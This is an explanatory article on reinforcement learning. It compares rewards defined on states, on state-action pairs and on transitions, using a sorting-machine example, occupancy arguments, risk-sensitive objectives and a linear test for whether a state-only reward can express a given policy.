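# Rewards on states, on actions and on transitions: which tasks each can express

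## Three forms of reward and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A designer specifies what the agent should do by writing the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers. The reward function can depend on only the situation the agent is in, on the situation and the action, or on the situation, the action and its result. In some environments, this choice determines whether the designer can specify a given behaviour at all, though authors often treat it as a matter of notation.

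### The environment and the sorting machine

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting point, a reward function, a discount factor and the dynamics. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and arrives in a next state s'. The dynamics are the probabilities T(s'|s,a) of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects these probabilities. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, advise reading this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

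As an example, consider a small sorting machine in which red and blue items arrive one at a time and an arm pushes each into a left or right bin. The machine has four states: red, blue, left bin and right bin. In the red and blue states, the agent chooses between the actions left and right, which always lead to the left bin and right bin respectively. In a bin state, the only action is wait, and the next step brings a new item. Each item, including the first, is independently red or blue with probability 1/2. The task is "red left, blue right".

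The two bin states record where the last item went but not what colour it was. "Left bin", for example, could follow an item of any colour. This does not break the Markov property, because that colour has no influence on what arrives next. A state can therefore contain everything needed for prediction and still omit something the machine's owner cares about.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions. The sorting machine has exactly four deterministic policies. The sorter policy does what the owner wants, the all-left and all-right policies ignore the colour, and the reverse sorter policy gets every item wrong.

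To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time. The return of a trajectory, meaning one particular run of states and actions, is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the first step and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and for 0.81 if it comes two steps later. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future weighs almost as much as the present. As long as γ stays below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum is finite even for a run that never ends: a constant reward of 1 adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The return from any step also equals the reward of that step plus γ times the return from the next one, a relation on which most of the theory rests.

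The dynamics are random, and the policy may be too, so one policy can produce many trajectories. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average return over those trajectories. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

### What the reward takes as input

A reward function's signature is the list of inputs it takes. A state-only reward, R(s), has the narrowest signature. It assigns one number to each state, and the agent receives that number whenever it is in that state, whatever it does next. A state-action reward, R(s,a), can assign different numbers to different actions in the same state. A transition reward, R(s,a,s'), can also vary with the state the action leads to.

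Sutton and Barto's recycling robot shows why someone would want the widest form. The robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is its battery charge, high or low. If it searches for cans on a low battery, the battery may hold out, in which case the state stays low and the robot gets a point for each can it finds. Or the battery may die, in which case somebody has to rescue and recharge the robot, which loses 3 points and returns to the high state. The reward depends on the outcome even though the state and action are the same in both cases, and Sutton and Barto's table has one row for each combination of state, action and next state.

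A fourth form, the arrival reward R(s'), is also common. It depends only on the state just entered, and the agent receives it in the step that enters that state. Goal-reaching tasks usually use this form. In a grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, for example, the agent gets +1 on entering the goal cell and −1 on entering the fire. An arrival reward and a state-only reward can consist of the same numbers, one per state, and differ only in when the agent receives them.

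Each wider form can express the narrower ones by being constant across the extra input. A state-only reward is a state-action reward that is equal across actions, and state-only, state-action and arrival rewards are all special cases of the transition reward. The open question is how much a designer loses by using a narrower form in place of a wider one.

For the sorting machine, a state-action reward can be written as R(red, left) = 1, R(blue, right) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The transition version is R(red, left, left bin) = 1, R(blue, right, right bin) = 1, and 0 otherwise. Since the arm never misses, these two functions give the same reward on every step that can occur. If the arm sometimes missed, they would differ, because the state-action reward would still be 1 when the arm chose the correct direction but missed the bin, while the transition reward would be 0.

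A state-only reward for the machine consists of four numbers, R(red), R(blue), R(left bin) and R(right bin). It is much less obvious whether any choice of these numbers makes the sorter better than the three alternatives.

### Authors' conventions

Published work uses all of these forms, often without comment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) sought to infer the reward behind optimal behaviour, using rewards on states alone. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list that paper and a 2004 paper by Pieter Abbeel and Ng among several with state-only rewards. Their own analysis uses state-action rewards, which may change from one time step to the next.

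Textbooks also vary in which form they use. In the exercises to Russell and Norvig's book, which the aimacode project hosts as *Making Complex Decisions*, most problems use R(s). One exercise mentions that the reward "sometimes" depends on the action or on the outcome as well, and the student must convert each form into the next narrower one. Sutton and Barto define both r(s,a) and r(s,a,s') as expected values because they allow the reward to be random. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that an agent may earn reward either for reaching a desirable state or for selecting a particular action, but its formal definition uses only r(s,a).

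The field still has not converged on one form. Among papers from 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* gives the ordinary reward function as R(s,a,s'), while *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses R(s,a).

The terminology can be misleading. In *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ma and Yu (2018) call R(s,a,s') "transition-based" and R(s,a) "state-based". Their state-based reward is a state-action reward in the terms used above. A reader who took it for R(s) would mistakenly apply results to state-only rewards that Ma and Yu proved for the more general R(s,a).

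Sutton and Barto write the reward for the action at time t as R with the index t+1, to stress that the reward and the next state arrive together, and they warn that many authors use the index t instead. The choice of index does not affect the return as long as the reward for the first action gets weight 1, the reward for the second gets γ, and so on.

### What counts as a task

To ask whether a form of reward can express a task, one must first describe the task without using rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by David Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues (2021), provides the account that most later work builds on. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something. Alice must first decide what she wants and then find a reward function that conveys it to Bob. Abel and colleagues keep these two steps separate, treat reward only as a way to convey what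 Alice wants, and offer three ways she might state it.

The simplest kind of task is a set of acceptable policies. Alice divides the deterministic policies into good and bad. A reward function expresses the set when, under it, all the good policies are optimal (and so equal in value) and every bad policy is strictly worse. For the sorting machine, the good set contains only the sorter.

Abel and colleagues also define a looser version, in which the good policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every bad one. Suppose the machine's owner would accept any policy that gets at least one colour right, so that only the reverse sorter is bad. At γ = 0.9, the state-action reward above gives the sorter a value of about 5.26, all-left and all-right about 2.63 each, and the reverse sorter 0. This satisfies the loose version but not the strict one, because the three good policies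 differ in value. Abel and colleagues take the strict version as standard. *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a later paper by two of the same researchers (Abel and Ho, 2026), uses the loose version, so it helps to check which version a given result concerns. Below, "set of acceptable policies" means the strict version.

A policy ordering is a more detailed way to express a task. Alice ranks policies against each other, possibly leaving some pairs unranked, and the reward has to reproduce every comparison she makes. This lets her distinguish among suboptimal policies, which a list of the best policies does not. In the grid world, an agent that walks straight into the fire and one that never leaves its starting cell are both suboptimal, yet few designers would be indifferent between them. The owner of the sorting machine might likewise rank the sorter first, all-left and all-right tied in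 the middle, and the reverse sorter last. A strict set of acceptable policies is an ordering with only two ranks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, mainly use "task" to mean a policy ordering.

In a trajectory ordering, Alice ranks individual runs of a fixed length N, and the reward must give them returns in the same order. Suppose two runs of the sorting machine both begin with a red item sent left, then a wait, then a blue item. The run that sends the blue item right should rank above the run that sends it left. Under the state-action reward it does, with a return of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 against 1. Probabilities don't affect such comparisons, because a finished run has a definite return. Abel and colleagues record a run as N state-action pairs. For a transition or arrival reward, the record must also include the state that follows the last action, because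 the final reward depends on it.

The two notions that concern policies score a policy by its start-state value, which is the expected return from the state in which the agent begins. Abel and colleagues chose this criterion because it is simpler than requiring a good policy to beat a bad one from every state, which they also considered. Actions in states a policy never reaches therefore have no effect on its score. The criterion still applies when the sorting machine's first item is random, because one can add a single starting state from which the machine moves to red or blue with equal probability. This delays everything by one step and multiplies every value by γ, which does not change the order of the policies.

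Abel and Ho argue that a single number in a reward function, such as a reward of 7, has meaning only through the preferences that the whole function induces. In the sorting machine, adding 3 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 30 at γ = 0.9, so their ranking stays the same.

The framework assumes that states and actions are finite in number, rewards and policies are deterministic, the discount factor belongs to the environment, and how quickly an agent would learn from the reward does not matter. Its most consequential assumption is that Alice receives the environment with its states and actions already fixed. She can choose the reward values, but she cannot add a state called "red item in left bin", although enlarging the state in this way is a common remedy in practice. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, the short version of the paper, suggests that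 failing to find a suitable reward may be a sign that the state description is inadequate. Abel and Ho report that Michael Bowling and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption of given states and let preferences and policies depend on the agent's whole stream of observations. The original assumption is realistic for a designer who has a simulator and a fixed state space. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of the three notions of task, there are tasks that no form of reward can express, even the one with the widest signature.

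### Occupancy

Value looks like a complicated quantity, an average over infinitely many possible futures. It becomes simple once one counts how often a policy does each thing. The occupancy of a state-action pair under a policy is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state:

ρ(s,a) = Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

A visit at the start has weight 1, a visit one step later has weight γ, and so on. The occupancy of a state, ρ(s), is the sum of ρ(s,a) over the actions available in s.

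The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of R(s,a) times the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at that step. The value adds these expected rewards over all t with weights γᵗ. R(s,a) itself does not change with t, so one can collect all the terms that contain it, and the factor that multiplies it is exactly ρ(s,a). The value of a policy is therefore the sum of reward times occupancy, and the same argument covers each signature:

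- for a state-only reward, the sum of R(s) ρ(s) over all states;
- for a state-action reward, the sum of R(s,a) ρ(s,a) over all pairs;
- for a transition reward, the sum of R(s,a,s') ρ(s,a) T(s'|s,a) over all triples.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses a more general form of the same identity. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and the value is the sum of the discounted feature counts with the same weights. With one feature per state-action pair, the feature counts are the occupancies.

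In the sorting machine, items appear at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and each is red or blue with probability 1/2. The states red and blue therefore each have occupancy ½(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(2(1−γ²)), or about 2.63 at γ = 0.9. A deterministic policy puts all of a state's occupancy on the action it chooses there. The table shows the resulting occupancies for the four policies, along with their values under the state-action reward that gives 1 for each correct push. It omits the bins, where this reward is 0.

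| Policy | red, left | red, right | blue, left | blue, right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | 2.63 | 0 | 0 | 2.63 | 5.26 |
| All-left | 2.63 | 0 | 2.63 | 0 | 2.63 |
| All-right | 0 | 2.63 | 0 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Reverse sorter | 0 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 0 | 0 |

The occupancies depend on the policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the starting point, but not on the reward, so a designer can compute them before choosing the rewards. Each requirement that one policy beat another then becomes a linear inequality in which the rewards are the only unknowns. Abel and colleagues find a suitable reward by solving such inequalities together. For example, if the bins give no reward, the requirement that the sorter beat all-left simplifies to R(blue, right) > R(blue, left).

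## Does the reward need to depend on the next state?

In the most common setting, the reward does not need to depend on the next state. A designer can replace any transition reward with a state-action reward that gives every policy the same value. The replacement can fail if the dynamics later change, if the task requires ranking individual runs, or if the agent optimizes something other than the average return.

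### Averaging over the next state

When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is random, so a transition reward is random too. Its expected value is

R̄(s,a) = the sum of T(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s') over all next states s'.

Suppose Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, which lasts with probability 0.8. If the battery lasts, the robot finds two cans and earns 2 points. Otherwise somebody has to rescue it, and it loses 3 points. The average reward for searching is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* gives the same averaging formula as a convenient shorthand. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, allow it only when the criterion for judging policies is based on expected rewards.

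To see why the averaged reward leaves every policy's value unchanged, start from the value under a transition reward, which is the sum of R(s,a,s') ρ(s,a) T(s'|s,a) over all triples. The occupancy ρ(s,a) does not depend on s'. One can therefore group the triples by state and action and take the occupancy outside each group:

value = Σ ρ(s,a) [ Σ T(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s') ] = Σ ρ(s,a) R̄(s,a),

where the outer sums run over state-action pairs and the inner sum over next states. The last expression is the value of the same policy under the state-action reward R̄. The argument works for every policy, including those that choose actions at random or remember the past, because the history has no effect on the next state once s and a are given.

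Since the two rewards agree on the value of every policy, they rank all policies identically. A state-action reward can therefore express every set of acceptable policies and every policy ordering that a transition reward can. A proof that no state-action reward expresses such a task also rules out all transition rewards. Considering only state-action rewards also leaves fewer unknown numbers when searching for a suitable reward. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 1,000 instead of up to 100,000.

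Many transition rewards have the same average over next states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a change from one of these to another "S'-redistribution". Such a change might raise the reward for one next state and lower it for another while keeping the average constant. They proved that a policy's Q-function, which gives the expected return of each action in each state, determines a transition reward only up to S'-redistribution.

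A designer with a transition reward can keep it without calculating the average, which would require knowing the dynamics. Ma and Yu point out that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each action's expected return from experience, averages over next states implicitly.

The derivation relies on three conditions:

- the agent acts under the same dynamics T that went into the average;
- the agent's objective is the expected return;
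- the task compares policies, not individual runs.

### When the dynamics change

Suppose the sorting machine has an unreliable gate between the arm and the bins. With probability 0.9, the gate sends an item in the direction the agent chose. Otherwise, it sends the item in the opposite direction. The owner uses a transition reward of 1 when a red item lands in the left bin or a blue item lands in the right bin, whatever the agent's action. All other transitions have a reward of 0.

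Averaging over the gate's behaviour gives a reward of 0.9 for "left" and 0.1 for "right" when the item is red, and the reverse when it is blue. At γ = 0.9, both forms of reward give the sorter policy a value of 4.74, all-left and all-right 2.63 each, and the reverse sorter 0.53. As long as the gate's behaviour doesn't change, the averaged reward can replace the original without changing any policy's value.

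Now suppose a technician services the gate and accidentally swaps its wires, so that "left" sends the item to the right bin 90% of the time. The correct averages change places:

| State and action | Average, original wiring | Average, swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| red, left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| red, right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| blue, left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| blue, right | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the owner keeps the old averaged reward, the agent continues to choose "left" for red items and missorts 90% of them. Its measured value stays at 4.74, so the owner would not notice the fault by watching the reward. Under the transition reward, the value of the old policy falls to 0.53, and an agent that continues to learn will switch to "right" for red items.

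No state-action reward works under both wirings, even if it also rewards the agent in the bin states. Let d be R(red, left) − R(red, right), and let k be the extra return that "left" brings from the bin states under the original wiring, which is 0.8γ times the amount by which the left bin's reward exceeds the right bin's. For red items to go left under the original wiring, d + k must be positive. Under the swapped wiring, the bins' contribution changes sign and the agent must choose "right", so d − k must be negative. Both conditions hold only if k is positive. By the same reasoning, blue items, which must go right, require k to be negative. But k is the same for both colours, because the bin states do not record colour, so it cannot meet both requirements.

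A reward that depends on s' can still fail when the dynamics change. For a red item, the earlier transition reward for the reliable machine requires both the "left" action and the left bin. With the swapped gate, "left" would earn 0.1 on average under that reward and "right" would earn nothing, so the agent would again choose the wrong action. For the reward to stay correct when the dynamics change, the designer has to write it in terms of the result that matters and leave out the action that used to produce it.

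Sometimes, however, the action is what matters. Abel and colleagues constructed two environments with the same states and actions but opposite action effects. From the start, the agent moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In one environment, the first action then keeps the agent in place and the second moves it to the other state. In the other environment, these effects are swapped. The acceptable policies take the first action in state 1 and the second action in state 2. A state-only reward can express this task in either environment alone, by making state 1 attractive in one and state 2 attractive in the other, but no single state-only reward works in both. Abel and colleagues suspected that similar cases exist for the wider forms. In this case, though, a state-action reward of 1 for each required action and 0 otherwise works in both environments, since only the acceptable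 policies earn 1 at every step after the first. A state-action reward is robust to rewiring when the owner cares which action the agent takes, but the reward has to depend on s' when the owner cares where the item ends up.

Two transition rewards can have the same average for every state and action under one set of dynamics, yet differ by any amount on average under another. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the old and new probabilities of the next state differ, a designer can fix the average reward under the old dynamics and choose any average under the new ones. This is possible because two different probability distributions give two independent linear equations in the rewards, which always have a solution. For a red item and the action "left", the owner's reward is 1 for the left bin and 0 for the right bin. A reward of 0 for the left bin and 9 for the right bin has the same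 average under the original wiring, 0.9. After the swap, the first reward averages 0.1 and the second averages 8.1.

This matters most when an algorithm inferred the reward from behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that, in this setting, even a state-action reward must be identifiable up to a constant to guarantee transfer to new dynamics. A designer who wrote the reward can solve the problem more easily by keeping the original transition reward and recomputing the average whenever the dynamics change.

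### When the task ranks individual runs

Suppose instead that the gate is broken and sends each item to either bin with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does. All policies now sort equally well, but the owner would still rank any run in which the item landed in the matching bin above any run in which it did not.

Consider runs that consist of one item, which the agent tries to send left, and the wait that follows. There are four of them. Under a state-action reward their returns are:

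- red item, left bin (match): R(red, left) + γR(left bin, wait)
- blue item, right bin (match): R(blue, left) + γR(right bin, wait)
- red item, right bin (mismatch): R(red, left) + γR(right bin, wait)
- blue item, left bin (mismatch): R(blue, left) + γR(left bin, wait)

With any state-action reward, the returns of the two matches add up to the same total as the returns of the two mismatches, because both sums contain the same four terms. If both matches had higher returns than both mismatches, the first sum would be larger, so no state-action reward can express the owner's ranking. The transition reward from the previous example can, with a return of 1 for each match and 0 for each mismatch. Averaging that reward over the random gate gives 0.5 for every push, so all four runs have the same return.

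The earlier proof does not apply here because it weighted each next state by its probability. In a finished run, the item has gone into one bin, and the probability of its going into the other does not affect the return. This difference disappears if the state and action determine the next state, as in the original machine.

Abel and colleagues give a method for finding a reward that matches a trajectory ordering. They assume, "for simplicity", that the reward depends on state and action. The method would therefore report that no suitable reward exists for the broken gate. It can cover transition rewards if each unknown stands for a transition instead of a state-action pair.

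Rankings of this kind are common in practice. One popular way to train a reward function is to have people watch pairs of short recordings and say which shows better behaviour. Skalse and colleagues analysed an idealised version in which people can compare fragments of any length and sometimes err, more often when the two returns are close. With unlimited data, these comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur, so they contain the information about s' that the values of policies leave out. If people care where items land, a state-action reward may fit their answers poorly no matter how much data the designer collects.

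### When the objective is not the expected return

A high average return can come with a serious risk. A shop might accept a slightly lower expected profit for a better chance of covering its rent, and the designer of a self-driving car has strong reasons to care about rare outcomes. Objectives that account for the spread of returns, or the chance of a bad one, are called risk-sensitive.

In the broken gate example, averaging the reward preserves the mean return but removes the risk. Under the transition reward, each item earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and at γ = 0.9 the return has a mean of 2.63 and a standard deviation of about 0.85. Under the averaged reward, each item earns exactly 0.5, and the return is 2.63 in every run.

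*Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) works through an example small enough to check by hand. A shop that can hold two items starts empty and trades for two periods. Placing an order costs 4 plus 2 per item, each sale brings in 8, and each item left at the end is worth 1. In each period customers want zero, one or two items, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The profit depends on how many items the shop sells, and therefore on the next stock level. The paper compares this transition reward with its average over the possible next stock levels. Unsurprisingly, the same policy maximizes expected profit under both rewards, which is to order two items when the shop is empty and nothing otherwise.

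They then asked for the best achievable chance of reaching a profit target. With a target of 7.5, the shop should begin by ordering two items for 8:

- With probability 0.25 both sell, the shop is 8 ahead, and it can stop ordering.
- With probability 0.5 one sells and the shop has broken even. The other item sells in the second period with probability 0.75, which brings the profit to 8.
- With probability 0.25 neither sells and the shop is 8 behind. It reaches the target only if both sell in the second period, which has probability 0.25.

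The total chance is 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.0625 = 0.6875. Under the averaged reward, the first period yields exactly 0 whatever the customers do. The shop then reaches the target only if it still has both items, because the averaged reward is 8 with two items in stock and 6 with one. The chance of this is 0.25. For a target of 9, the correct chance is 0.3125, but the averaged reward gives 0.1875.

Ma and Yu (2018) extended the problem to an unlimited number of periods with a discount factor of 0.95. They kept the capacity, order costs, price and demand probabilities the same and added a storage fee of 1 per item. They fixed a policy that restocks to two items in every period and estimated the distribution of its return by a normal curve with a calculated mean and variance. The variance formula they used requires a reward that does not depend on the next state, so they applied it once after averaging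 the reward and once after enlarging the state, which preserved every actual reward.

To check the estimates, they simulated the process 50 times for 1,000 steps each. They measured error as the largest gap, across all levels, between the estimated and simulated probabilities that the return stays below a given level. The estimate that used the averaged reward had an error of about 0.145, and the one that kept every reward had an error of about 0.012. The smaller error suggests that the normal curve fitted well in this example, so nearly all of the larger error came from averaging.

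The study also computed Value-at-Risk, a measure from finance that relates a level of return to the probability of exceeding it. Averaging the reward changed the best probability of reaching a target under any deterministic policy by up to about 0.150. A manager who relied on the averaged reward could therefore misjudge the chance of reaching a target by up to about 15 percentage points. This is a single toy problem, and the size of the error will differ elsewhere.

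Ma and Yu explain the error by splitting the variance of the reward at each step into two parts. One part comes from differences between states and actions, and the other from differences between the possible outcomes of the same state and action. When the shop is empty and orders two items, its profit for the period is −8, 0 or 8, with a variance of 32. Averaging replaces all three profits with 0, which removes this variance but leaves the part that comes from differences between states and actions.

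This explanation covers the reward at a single step, but the return can behave differently because rewards at different steps may offset each other. Suppose that, in the machine with the random gate, the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever an item lands in the left bin and −1/γ during the wait that follows. After discounting, the return is 0 in every run. If the designer averages the first reward, the agent receives 0.5 for each push but still receives a discounted −1 whenever the item lands in the left bin. Each item then contributes either 0.5 or −0.5, so averaging has added risk to a return that had none, and the risk under the averaged reward is not a lower bound on the original risk.

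Other risk measures have the same problem. Ma and Yu (2019), in *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping*, tested two in a process with two states. The first subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the expected return. The second, exponential utility, is approximately the expected return plus β/2 times the variance, where a negative β represents aversion to risk. For both measures, estimates from the averaged reward differed from the simulated values, while estimates that preserved the individual rewards were close to them. For exponential utility, this was true only when β was near zero, because the approximation breaks down further from zero and makes both estimates inaccurate.

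Before these experiments, a footnote in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) had explained that the mean reward for each state and action is enough in standard problems, but that random rewards are themselves a source of risk. *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also notes that some criteria need the reward for each next state.

Recent work on risk uses both forms. Much of it concerns conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) defines the reward as R(s,a,s'), whereas *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) uses R(s,a), as does the cost function in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026). R(s,a) is enough in some environments,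 because the state and action fix the reward. But if the reward also depends on the next state, averaging over next states before applying a CVaR method makes the method optimise the wrong distribution.

In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean, and averaging the reward over next states changes that distribution. The optimal policy stays the same if the agent chooses actions by the mean alone, but it may change if the agent uses any other feature of the distribution.

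### A checklist for dropping s'

1. Could the agent face different dynamics later, for example after a repair, through wear, or in moving from a simulator to a real machine? If so, and the result matters more than the action, keep s' and write the reward in terms of the result. Recomputing the average after each change also works, provided somebody notices the change.
2. Under the current dynamics, can the same action in the same state lead to different rewards? If not, s' is redundant for runs and risk as well as for expected returns, and the remaining questions do not matter.
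3. Does the task rank individual runs, or will the reward be fitted to people's comparisons of runs? If so, keep s'.
4. Does the objective involve variance, a worst case, a target or anything else besides the expected return? If so, keep s', or enlarge the state so that it records what the reward needs.
5. If none of these is a reason to keep s', replace the reward with its average over next states. If the dynamics are unknown, keep the transition reward and use an algorithm that learns expected returns.

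## Testing whether a reward on states alone can express the task

State-only rewards are simple to write, and *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) describes them as insensitive to changes in the dynamics and therefore suitable for transfer to new environments. But state-only rewards cannot express every task that a state-action reward can. Whether a state-only reward can make a given policy the best one depends only on where each action leads, so a designer can check this before choosing any rewards.

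### The sorting machine

Suppose some state-only reward made the sorter better than the other three policies. When a red item arrives, the agent receives R(red) whichever way it pushes, so the two actions can differ only in the return that follows. Pushing left is better only if V(left bin) > V(right bin), where V is the expected return from a state onwards. For a blue item, pushing right is better only if V(right bin) > V(left bin). These conditions can't both hold, so no state-only reward expresses "red left, blue right".

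Each bin is followed by a new item with the same colour probabilities, so V(left bin) − V(right bin) equals R(left bin) − R(right bin). If the left bin has the higher reward, all-left is the only optimal policy, and if the right bin does, all-right is. If the rewards are equal, all four policies are optimal. A reward on states alone therefore cannot make the sorter or the reverse sorter the only optimal policy.

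Occupancy gives a second proof, which also covers other tasks. The value of a policy under a state-only reward is the sum of R(s) ρ(s), so two policies with the same state occupancy have the same value whatever the reward. At γ = 0.9 the occupancies are:

| Policy | red | blue | left bin | right bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Reverse sorter | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
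| All-left | 2.63 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 0 |
| All-right | 2.63 | 2.63 | 0 | 4.74 |

Perfect sorting and perfect mis-sorting have identical rows, so every state-only reward gives them the same value. Their row is also the average of the all-left and all-right rows, so the sorter's value is always halfway between the values of those two policies and cannot exceed both.

Because the rows are identical, a reward on states alone also cannot express the more lenient task in which the owner accepts any policy that gets at least one colour right. That task requires the reverse sorter to have a lower value than the sorter.

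### A test for any deterministic policy

The first argument generalises. Let π be a deterministic policy and π(s) the action it chooses in state s. Some state-only reward makes π the only optimal policy exactly when one can assign a number v(s) to every state such that, for every state s and every alternative action a,

Σ T(s'|s,π(s)) v(s') > Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s'),

where both sums run over the next states s'. In other words, the chosen action must lead to a strictly higher expected v than each alternative. A state with only one action imposes no condition.

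To see that the condition is necessary, suppose a reward R makes π uniquely optimal, and let v(s) be the expected return from s under π. Taking another action a once in s and then following π gives an expected return of R(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s'). The action taken under π must give a strictly higher return, since otherwise a policy that takes a in s would do at least as well as π. R(s) cancels from both sides, and dividing by γ gives the inequality above.

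To see that it is sufficient, start from numbers v that satisfy the inequalities and define

R(s) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,π(s)) v(s').

Moving the last term to the other side shows that v(s) equals the reward in s plus γ times the expected v of the next state. The expected returns under π satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution when γ is below 1, so v(s) is the expected return from s. By the inequalities, every alternative action is strictly worse than the chosen one, so π is the only optimal policy.

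The all-left policy passes the test with v(left bin) = 1 and v = 0 in the other three states, because left then leads to a state with value 1 and right to a state with value 0 for both colours. At γ = 0.9 the formula gives R(left bin) = 1, R(right bin) = 0 and R(red) = R(blue) = −0.9. The negative rewards don't change which policy is best, because items arrive at the same rate under every policy. Setting them to 0 also works and corresponds to a different v.

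The discount factor γ does not appear in the inequalities, so a policy that fails the test at one value of γ fails at every other value. The one exception is γ = 0, where the agent ignores all later states and every action ties. Otherwise, γ affects only the reward one recovers from v. At γ = 0.5, for example, R(red) would be −0.5.

The test requires the chosen action to be best in every state, including states the policy never visits. Under the start-state criterion of Abel and colleagues, those states do not count, so no reward of any form can separate two policies that differ only in an unreachable state. A designer who does not care about unvisited states can drop their inequalities. The designer then replaces the expected v under π with the highest expected v that any action offers in the formula for those states' rewards.

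A standard linear programming solver can run the test. It keeps every v(s) between −1 and 1 and maximizes the smallest gap between the two sides of the inequalities. The policy passes if this gap is positive. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 100 unknown values of v and 900 inequalities. The more general method of Abel and colleagues compares the policy with each of the 900 policies that differ from it in exactly one state. That method has to calculate an occupancy for each of them, whereas the inequalities in v use the dynamics directly.

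### Ng and Russell's condition

The test is a simplified form of a known result in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised the rewards that make a given policy optimal. They label the actions so that the policy always takes action a₁. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose rows give the next-state probabilities from each state, let I be the identity matrix, and let R be the column of state rewards. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition as

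(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every other action a, with one inequality per state. The policy is optimal exactly when this holds, and it is the only optimal policy if every inequality is strict.

The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is v, the column of expected returns under the policy. Substituting v turns the strict condition into (P_a₁ − P_a)v > 0, the test above. Because I − γP_a₁ is invertible, every v corresponds to exactly one R, so searching over v misses no reward. The discount factor determines which R belongs to which v, but not whether a suitable v exists. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) proves the condition for policies written in the general form π(s) and traces such sets of rewards to a 1966 paper by Smallwood.

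The difference between ≥ and > matters in practice. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward of 0 everywhere always satisfies the weak condition (≥) but makes every policy optimal. For the sorter, the weak condition forces the two bins to have equal rewards, so every solution also makes every policy optimal.

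Ng and Russell recognised the problem and proposed choosing a reward that separates the policy from its alternatives as much as possible. Their linear program maximises the sum, over the states, of the gap between the chosen action and the next best one, minus a penalty for large rewards. For the sorter, the gap is 0 under every permitted reward, so the penalty makes all the rewards 0. A designer who checks only whether the program found a solution would mistake this for a success.

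The condition also depends on the type of agent. An entropy-regularised agent earns a bonus for acting randomly, and the reward must reproduce its exact action probabilities. For this agent, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) therefore derives equations instead of inequalities.

### What a failed test looks like

If no suitable v exists, one can demonstrate this without searching through all possible values. Call it a deviation when the agent takes an alternative action a in a state s where the policy would choose π(s). The test fails exactly when one can give the deviations weights w(s,a), none negative and adding up to 1, such that for every next state s'

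Σ w(s,a) T(s'|s,π(s)) = Σ w(s,a) T(s'|s,a),

where the sums run over the deviations. This weighted mix of deviations leaves the distribution of next states unchanged.

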